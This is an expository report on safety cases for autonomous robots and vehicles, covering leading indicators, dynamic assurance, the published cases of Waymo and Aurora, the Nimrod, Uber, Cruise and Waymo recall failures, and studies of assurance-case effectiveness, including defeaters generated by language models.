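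Suppose a fleet of 40 robots meets 16,000 people a day. The limit of one missed person in 200,000 encounters gives a lagging indicator, but the fleet needs 12.5 days to reach 200,000 encounters. Even if it misses people at twice the permitted rate, it has a 14% chance of recording no misses in that time.

A leading indicator could count people whom the network first detects at less than 5 metres, a metre before the limit. If this normally happens once in 1,000 encounters, the developers expect 16 cases a day and might set the threshold at 32. If 5% of people then start wearing the new vest, and the network detects one in 20 of them this late, the daily count rises to about 55 and the maker learns of the problem within a day.

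The indicator misses people the network never detects, because the network can't record the distance to them. The developers also need the robots to save recordings in which the laser scanner found a moving object and the network found nobody, so staff can check what the object was.

### Safe records and shrinking margins

Indicators are also useful when nothing seems wrong. Denney and Pai describe "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safeguards to improve performance and take the absence of accidents as proof that the system is still safe. They illustrate it with invented figures for an aircraft that taxis by camera. One safeguard switches off the vision system when the runway markings are hard to see. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests, an estimated reliability of 75%.

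The operator then wants aircraft off the runway faster, so it lets the aircraft deviate further before this safeguard acts. The safeguard fails in 4 of the next 10 taxi runs. Combining these runs with the tests lowers its estimated reliability only to 71%. The failures also suggest that the markings are obscured more often than expected. Together, these two revisions raise the estimated chance of leaving the side of the runway from 16 to 24 in a million, about 1.5 times the approved level. The aircraft stays in the same official risk category, so a manager who checks only the category would miss the increase.

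If the operator also delays emergency braking, the chance rises to 240 in a million, 15 times the approved level. That exceeds the safety target even if no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai recommend tracking the ratio of current to approved risk because its trend can reveal such drift early. The calculation depends on the earlier estimates and on tests that represent real operation, so the trend is more credible than the absolute figures.

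### What the European Commission's figures validate

An indicator based on warning signs is useful only if the signs are related to harm. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a study of this relationship to the UN group that drafts rules for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the study used data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It tested how well two kinds of measure distinguish crashes from normal driving. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, had an area under the curve of 0.883. The figure was 0.832 for time to collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed or direction.

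The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen crash gets a more dangerous rating than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Random guessing would give 0.5. The study therefore supports the claim that both measures help distinguish crashes from normal driving, and that headway does so somewhat better than time to collision.

These figures don't determine an alarm threshold. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of crashes and flags 20% of normal driving, which is plausible for a measure with an area of about 0.88. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, only about one alarm in 25,000 comes from a crash. A company could still watch for a rise in alarms across a fleet, but it couldn't treat each alarm as evidence that a claim is false.

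A safety metric can identify crashes very well and still give no useful warning, because the gap between two cars is bound to be small just before they collide. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) proposes judging metrics by whether they raise an alarm before the collision becomes unavoidable.

The data also come from human drivers, whose ordinary trips were recorded from start to finish in an American study called SHRP 2. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) explains that software searched these recordings for signs such as hard braking and swerving, and that people then checked the video. Automated cars may crash for other reasons. A car that keeps a generous distance from the vehicle ahead can still fail to detect a pedestrian, and neither headway nor time to collision will reveal this if the car calculates them from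 its own detections. Before using such an indicator in a safety case, a company needs evidence from its own vehicles that worse values are associated with more harm.

### Dynamic assurance cases

Indicators usually inform decisions over days or weeks. A dynamic assurance case also includes calculations that the machine repeats while it operates, so it can respond when confidence in a claim falls.

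*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) gives an early example for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by camera. The claim was that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network with more than two million weights estimated the aircraft's position and heading from pictures, and conventional software steered. A separate probabilistic model used the current picture, the network's recent estimates and a check for unfamiliar pictures to calculate the probability that the aircraft was actually within 2 metres, and to forecast that probability for the next two seconds.

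If the probability of being outside the limit reached 30%, the claim no longer counted as true. The system converted the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop. The team set the threshold by engineering judgement, because a lower one would have stopped the aircraft too often and a higher one would have increased the risk of its leaving the runway.

Asaadi and colleagues tested the method in a flight simulator. In one test, the weather was overcast, but the network had been trained in clear weather. The network's own estimates revealed only 1% of the occasions when the aircraft was more than 2 metres off the line. The probabilistic model identified 99% of them, but it also raised a false alarm on 20% of the occasions when the aircraft was within the limit. The researchers were "cautiously optimistic" about the model and reported difficulty in getting enough useful data. The model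 was trained on simulated pictures, so it needs its own evidence before anyone relies on it in a real aircraft.

Later work extends the idea to other parts of the case. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues (2024) propose connecting an assurance case to the software operators use to supervise a remote vehicle. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* updates confidence in a simulated traffic-cone detector.

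Adding new results to old ones can hide a sudden drop in performance. The cone detector had found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106. If it then missed ten in a row, its estimated detection rate would fall only from 95.6% to 95.2%. The method therefore lowers confidence immediately when an indicator crosses its threshold and restores it gradually during good performance. This makes the case respond faster, but the confidence value is no longer an ordinary estimate of how often the detector fails, so it is better suited to prompting a review than to proving that a machine meets a numerical limit.

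### How far companies practise this

Most of these methods are still proposals or prototypes. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the pre-deployment part of their framework, and Denney and Pai describe a preliminary tool. Nirujan and colleagues find a similar pattern in their November 2026 review of machine-learning operations. Many of the 44 studies they reviewed propose designs or build prototypes, but few evaluate them over long periods in production. Two of the studies connect pipelines to certification, one for railways and one for aviation.

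Evidence from public software projects suggests that everyday practice is further behind. One study in the review examined 53,925 open-source repositories and found that developers use simple tools for tracking experiments much more than tools for checking models after deployment or detecting changes in data. Another examined 85 projects that use software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Their developers mostly logged training scores and technical performance, and rarely kept the results that an auditor of fairness or privacy would need.

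Open-source projects may differ greatly from companies that build safety-critical robots, which have stronger reasons to keep records and seldom publish them. The review also covers "responsible AI" in general, of which safety is only one part. Its boundaries were hard to apply, and two reviewers who read the full texts had low agreement on which studies to include (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review's findings give reason to doubt that continuous assurance is common, but they don't show how many robot makers practise it.

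The review also identifies problems a company would face after installing such a system. Monitors can produce so many unhelpful alerts that staff ignore them or switch them off. Documents written by hand soon stop matching the code. Responsibility is often unclear when data engineers, model developers and outside suppliers each control part of the pipeline.

### Current files and old reasoning

Critics can object that automation keeps the paperwork current without anyone reconsidering the reasoning behind it. If nobody entered reversing as a hazard in the robot's hazard log, the pipeline will rerun every test linked to the log, and every weekly release will pass. Seeing every test pass may even discourage people from asking what is missing.

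In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a set of slides for NASA, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) say that developers should not have to update arguments often, because an argument that needs changing after the system has been in operation was invalid to begin with. In the vest example, the developers had argued that their pictures covered what people wear in warehouses, which was already false before anyone bought the vest.

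Supporters of automation can reply that the realistic alternative is a case that people update late and by hand, which has the same gaps plus out-of-date evidence. A pipeline can at least show reviewers what changed and spare them from searching for test reports. Asaadi and colleagues have the machine recalculate numbers during a mission and people revise the argument between missions, since the argument's main purpose is to convince people.

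This reply is convincing only if the company uses the time it saves to re-examine the argument. The company could require a full review after a fixed number of releases, and also whenever an unlisted hazard appears or nobody can explain an indicator result. Someone who did not write the argument should lead the review. In the vest example, the pipeline can confirm that the retrained network detects the vest. The reviewer should ask why the data requirements did not cover the vest, and whether they also omit rain capes, costumes or people hidden behind the boxes they carry.

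## Published company safety cases and cases that failed

Two American companies that run driverless vehicles on public roads, Waymo with robotaxis and Aurora with freight trucks, have published parts of their safety cases. Makers of warehouse and humanoid robots do not appear to have published anything comparable. The developers of SMIRK released their whole safety case, but the system brakes only a simulated car.

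### Waymo's case for its release process

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how Waymo constructs its safety case. The top-level goal is "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how automotive standards define safety. Waymo divides the risk among three kinds of hazard. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car. The paper covers only the method and does not include the case itself.

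Two years later, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) set out the main branches, listing twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo applies to each release. Several concern driving. Waymo predicts collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with a human benchmark. It also simulates conflicts that other road users start and checks whether the car avoids a collision as well as a sober, attentive driver would. Further criteria cover traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, rare severe crashes, and cars that get stuck in the road. The rest concern engineering work, including whether staff have finished the hazard analysis, verified the requirements, dealt with security flaws and resolved known bugs.

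Senior staff at Waymo weigh the twelve results together, and no criterion automatically outranks the others. Waymo doesn't combine the results into one number because Favarò and colleagues consider a fully quantitative total currently unachievable. Each method's owner proposes targets and reports results, a steering committee makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. The board can also exclude some conditions, such as dense fog, or cap the fleet's mileage in each city.

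Waymo's safety case argues that this process is sound and that any release that passes it will therefore be acceptably safe. Waymo can then update its software without writing a new case each time, but a mistake in one of the methods could affect every release. Waymo safety specialists who did not develop the methods write the case, and another Waymo employee checks it for bias.

Waymo does not publish its numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders know that Waymo sets a limit on predicted collisions, but not what the limit is or how close any release has come to it.

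### Aurora's case for each route

Aurora has published the top four levels of its argument. The top claim is that its "self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five sub-claims support it:

- The vehicle is safe in normal operation.
- It is safe when something fails.
- The company finds and resolves safety problems.
- The vehicle is safe in case of foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
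- The company itself is trustworthy.

Aurora adapts this framework to each vehicle and operational design domain. Its first driverless case covered the highway route between Dallas and Houston. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the company must "close" a case before it runs trucks without a driver. Staff close a claim when the truck passes the related tests. If the truck fails one, the Safety Review Board, a group of senior managers, can have the risk removed or reduced, or accept it. A closed case may therefore include requirements that the truck did not meet. Aurora launched its driverless service on the route in April 2025, and Beuse's *Guiding the Industry* (2025) reports that the company has since closed cases for several releases.

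Aurora's published evidence includes reconstructions of fatal crashes involving heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, Aurora's software could have been driving the vehicle that started the collision, and in simulation it avoided all 29. By the rule of three, it could still fail in up to about 10% of similar crashes. The set also contains only crashes caused by human drivers' mistakes, so it can't reveal crashes that only software would cause. Aurora does not publish the lower levels of the argument, its performance thresholds or the risks its board has accepted.

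Kodiak, another trucking company, reported in September 2026 that its driverless safety case was 93% complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). This figure is hard to interpret because the missing 7% could be routine paperwork or a critical claim, such as that the truck detects pedestrians.

### What the auditors examined

The German testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo and Aurora. In 2024 it spent two months on Aurora's safety management system, reading documents and interviewing the chief executive and randomly chosen employees. At Waymo it examined how staff write claims, identify evidence and manage the safety case. Waymo (2025) reports that the auditors found its programme consistent with an industry guide and with ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases. The auditors also spent several days observing the remote staff who advise cars in unusual situations.

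Aurora says a safety case needs both product evidence, such as test results, and process evidence, which shows that people produced those results with enough rigour and independence. The audits are process evidence. Neither company says the auditors judged whether its vehicles are safe enough, and the public knows of the findings mostly through the companies' own summaries.

### Waymo's crash record over 271 million miles

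Waymo's crash record is the best public product evidence. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
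| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower (841 fewer crashes) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower (357 fewer) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower (55 fewer) |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts. Waymo's analysts exclude freeways, give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and count crashes regardless of fault. They also raise the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

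Waymo wrote this analysis, but it used methods from peer-reviewed papers and published data that let others repeat the calculation. Waymo also worked with the insurer Swiss Re on a study of 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent-model cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

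*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in federal reports from all companies. Its results agree with Waymo's finding that driverless cars have especially few intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but they can't confirm the overall crash rates without mileage data.

The benchmark describes average driving, including by people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a car could beat it and still be worse than a careful driver. Waymo's analysts also can't adjust for time of day. Another limit analysts have raised is that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

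### Which claims the crash record can test

The record strongly supports the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average drivers on these streets. They have 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

The most minor crashes are frequent, but they are harder to compare with those of human drivers. In 41% of the Waymo collisions covered by one analysis, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. People seldom report such collisions, so there is no reliable figure for human drivers. Waymo could still use them to compare its own releases.

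The published figures imply about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. The estimate is uncertain because there were so few events, but the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is still roughly 85% to 99%.

Deaths are too rare to measure safety on their own. Waymo's total mileage is still just short of the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, and it includes a fatal crash if fault is ignored. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. For now, it relies partly on simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

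Aurora has much less field evidence. Its trucks had driven 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026 (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*). That is too few to pass Kalra and Paddock's test, even for reported crashes.

The Waymo total can't establish that the current software is safe, because it combines data from many releases. It also leaves out freeways and any dangerous behaviour that didn't end in a crash.

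### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2002 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", while giving the ministry the impression that the work was finished. The hazard log included the risk of fire from the duct, but the ministry's team rated it "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported BAE's work without reading its reports.

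Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But engineers had added in-flight refuelling only in 1982, so earlier flights gave no evidence that it was safe. The people preparing the case assumed its conclusion from the start and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave considered a missed warning.

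The safety case failed on its claim that the hazards had been identified and dealt with. Under Assurance 2.0, the open hazards would have left the top claim unsupported, however many others the engineers had closed. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and writing them with the people who operate the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

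### Uber's test car and its operator

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an operator behind the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then roughly 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 miles per hour, and firm braking would have stopped it in less than 30 metres. But the software repeatedly changed its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

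The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before acting. Uber's engineers had added this delay to prevent braking after false alarms. They relied on the operator to brake in a real emergency, but the operator had been looking at a phone.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and traced all three to a weak safety culture. Uber had no dedicated safety manager and had recently reduced the crew of each car from two to one. The safety of the tests depended on the assumption that one person would stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. Managers could have tested that assumption by checking recordings of the operators, but they rarely did.

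Uber later organised its safety work around five principles and published a safety case framework. Aurora bought Uber's self-driving unit in 2021, and the five branches of Aurora's safety case have the same names as those principles.

### Cruise's robotaxi pulls over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres.

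Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to leave the traffic lane after a side impact. A camera showed the woman's legs, but the software did not recognise that she was under the car.

Pulling over is a sensible response to many faults, but it is safe only if nobody is trapped under the vehicle. Cruise's engineers had treated it as safe after a collision too. In its 2025 report, Aurora describes a different response, in which a truck stays immobilised once it has stopped after a collision.

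Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven only about 5 million miles without drivers, so road testing would probably not have revealed the problem. Engineers could have found it by asking, for each kind of collision, where the injured person might be.

Cruise also failed in its duty to inform regulators. Staff played them a video of the crash but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of deliberate deception, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month to change how they respond to collisions. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December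 2024.

### Waymo's school buses and closed freeway lanes

In 2025 Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo changed its software, said all its cars had the update by 17 November 2025, and filed a recall in December. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the update.

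The later incidents contradict any claim that the update solved the problem, but they don't prove it was useless. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with about 171 million in all the years before. With that much more driving, there could be more incidents after the update than before even if it halved the rate of violations. A fair test would count violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

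In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the department acted because three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic.

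Waymo filed two recalls within days (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned intersections where people direct traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), though another report put the number at 3,871. Waymo had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

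Waymo responded by narrowing the operational design domain, one of the controls that Favarò and colleagues describe. The claim that the cars drive safely within their domain no longer has to cover freeways. To add freeways back, Waymo would need evidence that the cars recognise closed lanes and an explanation of why its earlier review approved the cars. Outsiders can follow the changes to the cars, but Waymo does not appear to have published any revised claims or targets, so they cannot tell whether or how the safety argument has changed.

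Waymo reported no collisions in either the school-bus or the closed-lane incidents. Its crash statistics could therefore look excellent while its cars broke rules that protect children and road workers. A company has to count violations as well as crashes to test claims that its cars obey those rules.

### Protections that people took for granted

In all these failures, people relied on a safeguard without enough evidence that it would work. The Nimrod team relied on the aircraft's long service and an independent adviser, Uber on its operator, Cruise on the pull-over manoeuvre, and Waymo on a software update.

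Some of the organisations also had the information they needed. BAE knew that many hazards were still open, Uber had recordings of its operators, and Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Better tests would not have helped much if nobody passed on or acted on the results.

The Nimrod inquiry shows that a written safety case can falsely reassure people. Uber had so little formal safety management that its crash can't show whether a good safety case would have prevented the death, only which assumption Uber should have questioned when writing one.

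### The missing comparison group

Companies choose what to publish, and they have little reason to release a weak argument or a list of accepted risks. Accident inquiries over-represent weak safety cases, because investigators study a case closely after people have died, when they already know which hazard mattered. Nobody counts equally poor cases for machines that never had a serious accident.

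Even Waymo's low crash rates don't show that its safety case made the cars safer, because better sensors, cautious driving and a careful choice of streets could have produced the same result. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare similar fleets developed with and without safety cases. No such comparison exists, because few companies run driverless vehicles and those companies differ in their technology, roads and management.

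## Experiments and surveys on whether assurance cases work

Researchers have no comparable fleets of machines with and without assurance cases to study, so they have looked for indirect evidence. They have interviewed experts, searched real cases for bad reasoning and written new cases to see what problems this revealed. This work can show whether a case helps people organise evidence or notice a flaw. None of the studies described here measures whether machines with assurance cases injure fewer people than similar machines approved another way.

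### Seven claims put to experts

The broadest study is *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, a report for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017). In an earlier report (2015), they had described twelve uses of assurance cases in different industries. For the 2017 report, they examined case studies and interviewed experts to test supporters' claims about the method. *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security* (Winstead, 2025) summarises their verdicts.

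| Claim about assurance cases | Verdict |
|---|---|
| They succeed where they are suitable | Well founded, on history and expert consensus |
| They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone | Easily substantiated |
| They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice | Appears well backed |
| They organise information more effectively | True, but the rigour often makes them harder to read |
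| They cope with modern certification problems | Largely supported, especially for complex or novel systems |
| They are an efficient route to certification | Maybe, once an organisation has experience |
| They are a practical way to establish due diligence | Appears well founded |

The first claim is hard to refute, because supporters can explain any failed case by saying that the method did not suit the system. The other verdicts are more useful. Experts can observe directly whether a case made somebody responsible for each hazard, so their agreement on that point is reasonable evidence. They are much less able to judge whether cases prevent accidents. Specialists in assurance cases also have a professional stake in the method.

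### Forty-five fallacies in three safety cases

Another approach is to count the mistakes in real cases. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found eight published safety arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two came from EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation. The third was a case that a Swiss clay formation could safely hold a radioactive waste store for at least ten million years. Two of the researchers independently read each argument and marked faulty reasoning, then agreed on a final list.

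| Safety case | Marked by reviewer A | Marked by reviewer B | Final list | On the list from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Waste store in Opalinus Clay | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Air-traffic management across Europe | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The most common mistake was to cite evidence irrelevant to the claim. In one argument, four statements supported the claim that the flight-crew training design was valid, but three of them meant only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The warehouse robot's developers would make the same mistake if they cited the existence of data requirements as evidence that their pictures were representative. Another argument was that Europe's airspace was safe because each region was safe, which left out what happens when controllers hand an aircraft from one region to the next.

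The total of 45 fallacies is weak evidence of how common fallacies are in safety cases, because the sample was tiny, the two air-traffic cases were preliminary, and 15 of the 45 repeated a single bad inference. The reviewers judged only the reasoning, so a system whose safety case contained a fallacy was not necessarily dangerous.

The two reviewers agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies, and either one working alone would have reported 26 or 27. They differed partly because reviewer A stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few instances. But they also disagreed about ambiguous wording. In the first case, each marked two passages as ambiguous, with no overlap. A company that relies on one reviewer should therefore expect to miss many flaws that a second would notice.

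Greenwell and colleagues turned their findings into a list of 33 fallacies in eight groups, written for engineers without training in logic. They planned controlled trials to test whether the list made students and engineers more accurate at finding planted fallacies.

### What a proof checker would miss

Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveyed twenty papers that proposed writing all or part of an assurance argument in a formal language, which might let a computer catch bad reasoning that people overlook. Six stated or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion, but none offered substantial evidence. Only one tried to show that the mistakes a machine could catch are common, by citing the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues had found.

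Graydon points out that none of those 45 fallacies was strictly the kind a proof checker catches, which is a mistake in the form of an argument, such as using a conclusion as its own premise. In his example, he gives a computer the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank. The computer concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river, because it can't detect that "bank" has two meanings.

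The robot's case could contain a similar mistake. "Detected" might mean in sub-claim 2 that the network has drawn a box around a person, and in sub-claim 3 that the stop logic has received a signal. If a filter between the network and the stop logic discards some boxes, the argument fails, but a proof checker that uses one symbol for both meanings would accept it.

Graydon also questions the value of making every step deductive, which Assurance 2.0 later recommended. He thinks adding a premise such as "all hazards have been identified" only moves the doubt to that premise. However, reviewers may plausibly question a claim more readily when it has its own box in the diagram. Someone would have to test this with them.

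Another drawback of formal logic is that managers, mechanical engineers and many assessors can't read it. Graydon proposes an experiment to weigh the benefits against the drawbacks. One group of volunteers would look for every kind of fallacy, and another would leave the formal ones to a machine. Researchers would compare how long each group took and count the formal fallacies that people missed. He would also measure how quickly and accurately people from different professions understand formal and ordinary versions of the same argument.

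Graydon records only differences of opinion about notation. Some engineers favour GSN or CAE diagrams, and others favour plain prose. Neither his survey nor the fallacy study contains measurements that would help the robot's maker choose among them.

### A new case for an old collider

*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented attempt to measure the benefit of writing a case. It studies the protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. This system must remove the particle beam within 400 microseconds of a dangerous failure. The researchers wrote a case for it by eliminative argumentation, working from public documents. The case had 506 elements and took four people 91.9 days. They compare this effort with the protection system's estimated cost of $200 million.

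They then showed CERN's experts the doubts they had raised but not found in the documents. The experts confirmed all of them and added only a few more.

This is good evidence that people can find realistic doubts by writing a case. It is less clear whether CERN gained much, because its engineers may already have known about problems that the public documents left out. The team was also unusually well prepared, since three of its four members worked for Critical Systems Labs, which specialises in assurance cases, makes the software they used, and had audited parts of the protection system between 2009 and 2012. No second team spent 91.9 days on an ordinary hazard analysis of the same system, so we can't tell whether the doubts came from the method or from experienced people reading carefully.

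### Cases in everyday practice

Viger and colleagues knew of only a few attempts to assess the benefits of assurance cases in practice, which they attribute to company secrecy. Interviewing practitioners is one way around that secrecy. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) draws on in-depth interviews with nine practitioners. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed people who had worked on real assurance cases and asked how they assess confidence, because researchers had proposed many methods but knew little about which ones people used. Interviews on this scale can reveal a problem but can't show how widespread it is.

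Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air-traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers may have to search for the argument, and can end up commenting on presentation instead of reasoning. Safety-case authors make this worse when they assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do.

Small companies have trouble at an earlier stage. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren et al., 2026) describes a firm without dedicated compliance staff. The relevant information was scattered across design documents, test reports and internal records, and it was often unclear which of these counted as evidence for which requirement.

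If these accounts are typical, people struggle mainly to find the evidence and follow the argument, and better formulas for calculating confidence would not help much with either.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer who developed STPA, argues that setting out to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias. To counter it, she would have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm. The standard example of this bias is the Nimrod team, which assumed that its aircraft was "safe anyway".

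Supporters of assurance cases reply that an independent reviewer should challenge the argument. The fallacy study partly supports them, since each reviewer caught mistakes that the other had missed. But a reviewer who sees only the document can't easily notice what it omits. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that the robot reverses won't ask why its hazard log leaves out reversing.

Another reply is that writers can be made to record defeaters, which are doubts about their own argument. A team at CERN did this and produced doubts that outside experts accepted. This shows that a team can look for problems in its own case, but not that it found more than it would have with another method.

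Supporters also point out that nobody has shown prescriptive standards to be better. A company that follows one wants approval just as much, and its staff can be just as optimistic when they complete a checklist. Airliner software has an excellent record under DO-178C, but that record has no control group either. None of the studies here compares accident rates for similar products approved by the two routes. Winstead's advice, which is sensible but rests on engineering judgement, is to use prescriptive rules for simple designs, established technology and limited consequences, and assurance cases for systems that are novel, complex or critical. This would put the robot's detector in the second group.

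Leveson's objection is most convincing when a company writes the assurance case after finishing the design, because the writers can then do little except defend it. It is less convincing when engineers start the case early, while they can still change the machine to address doubts.

### Doubts proposed by language models

A language model has no personal stake in the robot's approval, so it might raise doubts that the developers would rather not consider. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports two tests of this idea. In one, reviewers rated 171 defeaters that a model had generated for the collider and for an adaptive cruise control system. They checked whether each defeater identified what was wrong, where in the argument the problem lay and why it mattered. About 52% were concrete on all three points, and about 5% were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair.

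In the other test, eight practitioners used the tool while working on assurance cases. They added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases and found the tool especially useful for checking their work after a first attempt. About 23% of the defeaters came only from people and about 30% only from the model.

The ratings measure how well a doubt is expressed. They don't establish that the machine has the problem, which CERN experts confirmed for the doubts raised by people. The ratings also depend on the reviewer. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) compared two reviewers' ratings of these defeaters and found low agreement, with kappa values between −0.02 and 0.44. For the cruise control system, the two agreed on how well the "why" was explained for 42 of 75 defeaters, about as many as expected by chance, because both gave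 most of the explanations the top mark.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to rate defeaters, using the ratings the reviewers had agreed on. The software achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. It is more consistent than people, but it can only learn what those reviewers liked. It also scores relevance partly by how closely a defeater's wording resembles the rest of the case. A doubt about the robot reversing might get a low relevance score because the case never mentions reversing.

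Viger argues that mistakes in generating defeaters are less dangerous than mistakes elsewhere, since an invented defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence. This is true of a single defeater, but Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, warns that large numbers of them can overwhelm reviewers and displace their own thinking. A case with 200 answered defeaters also looks thorough, even if the most important one is missing.

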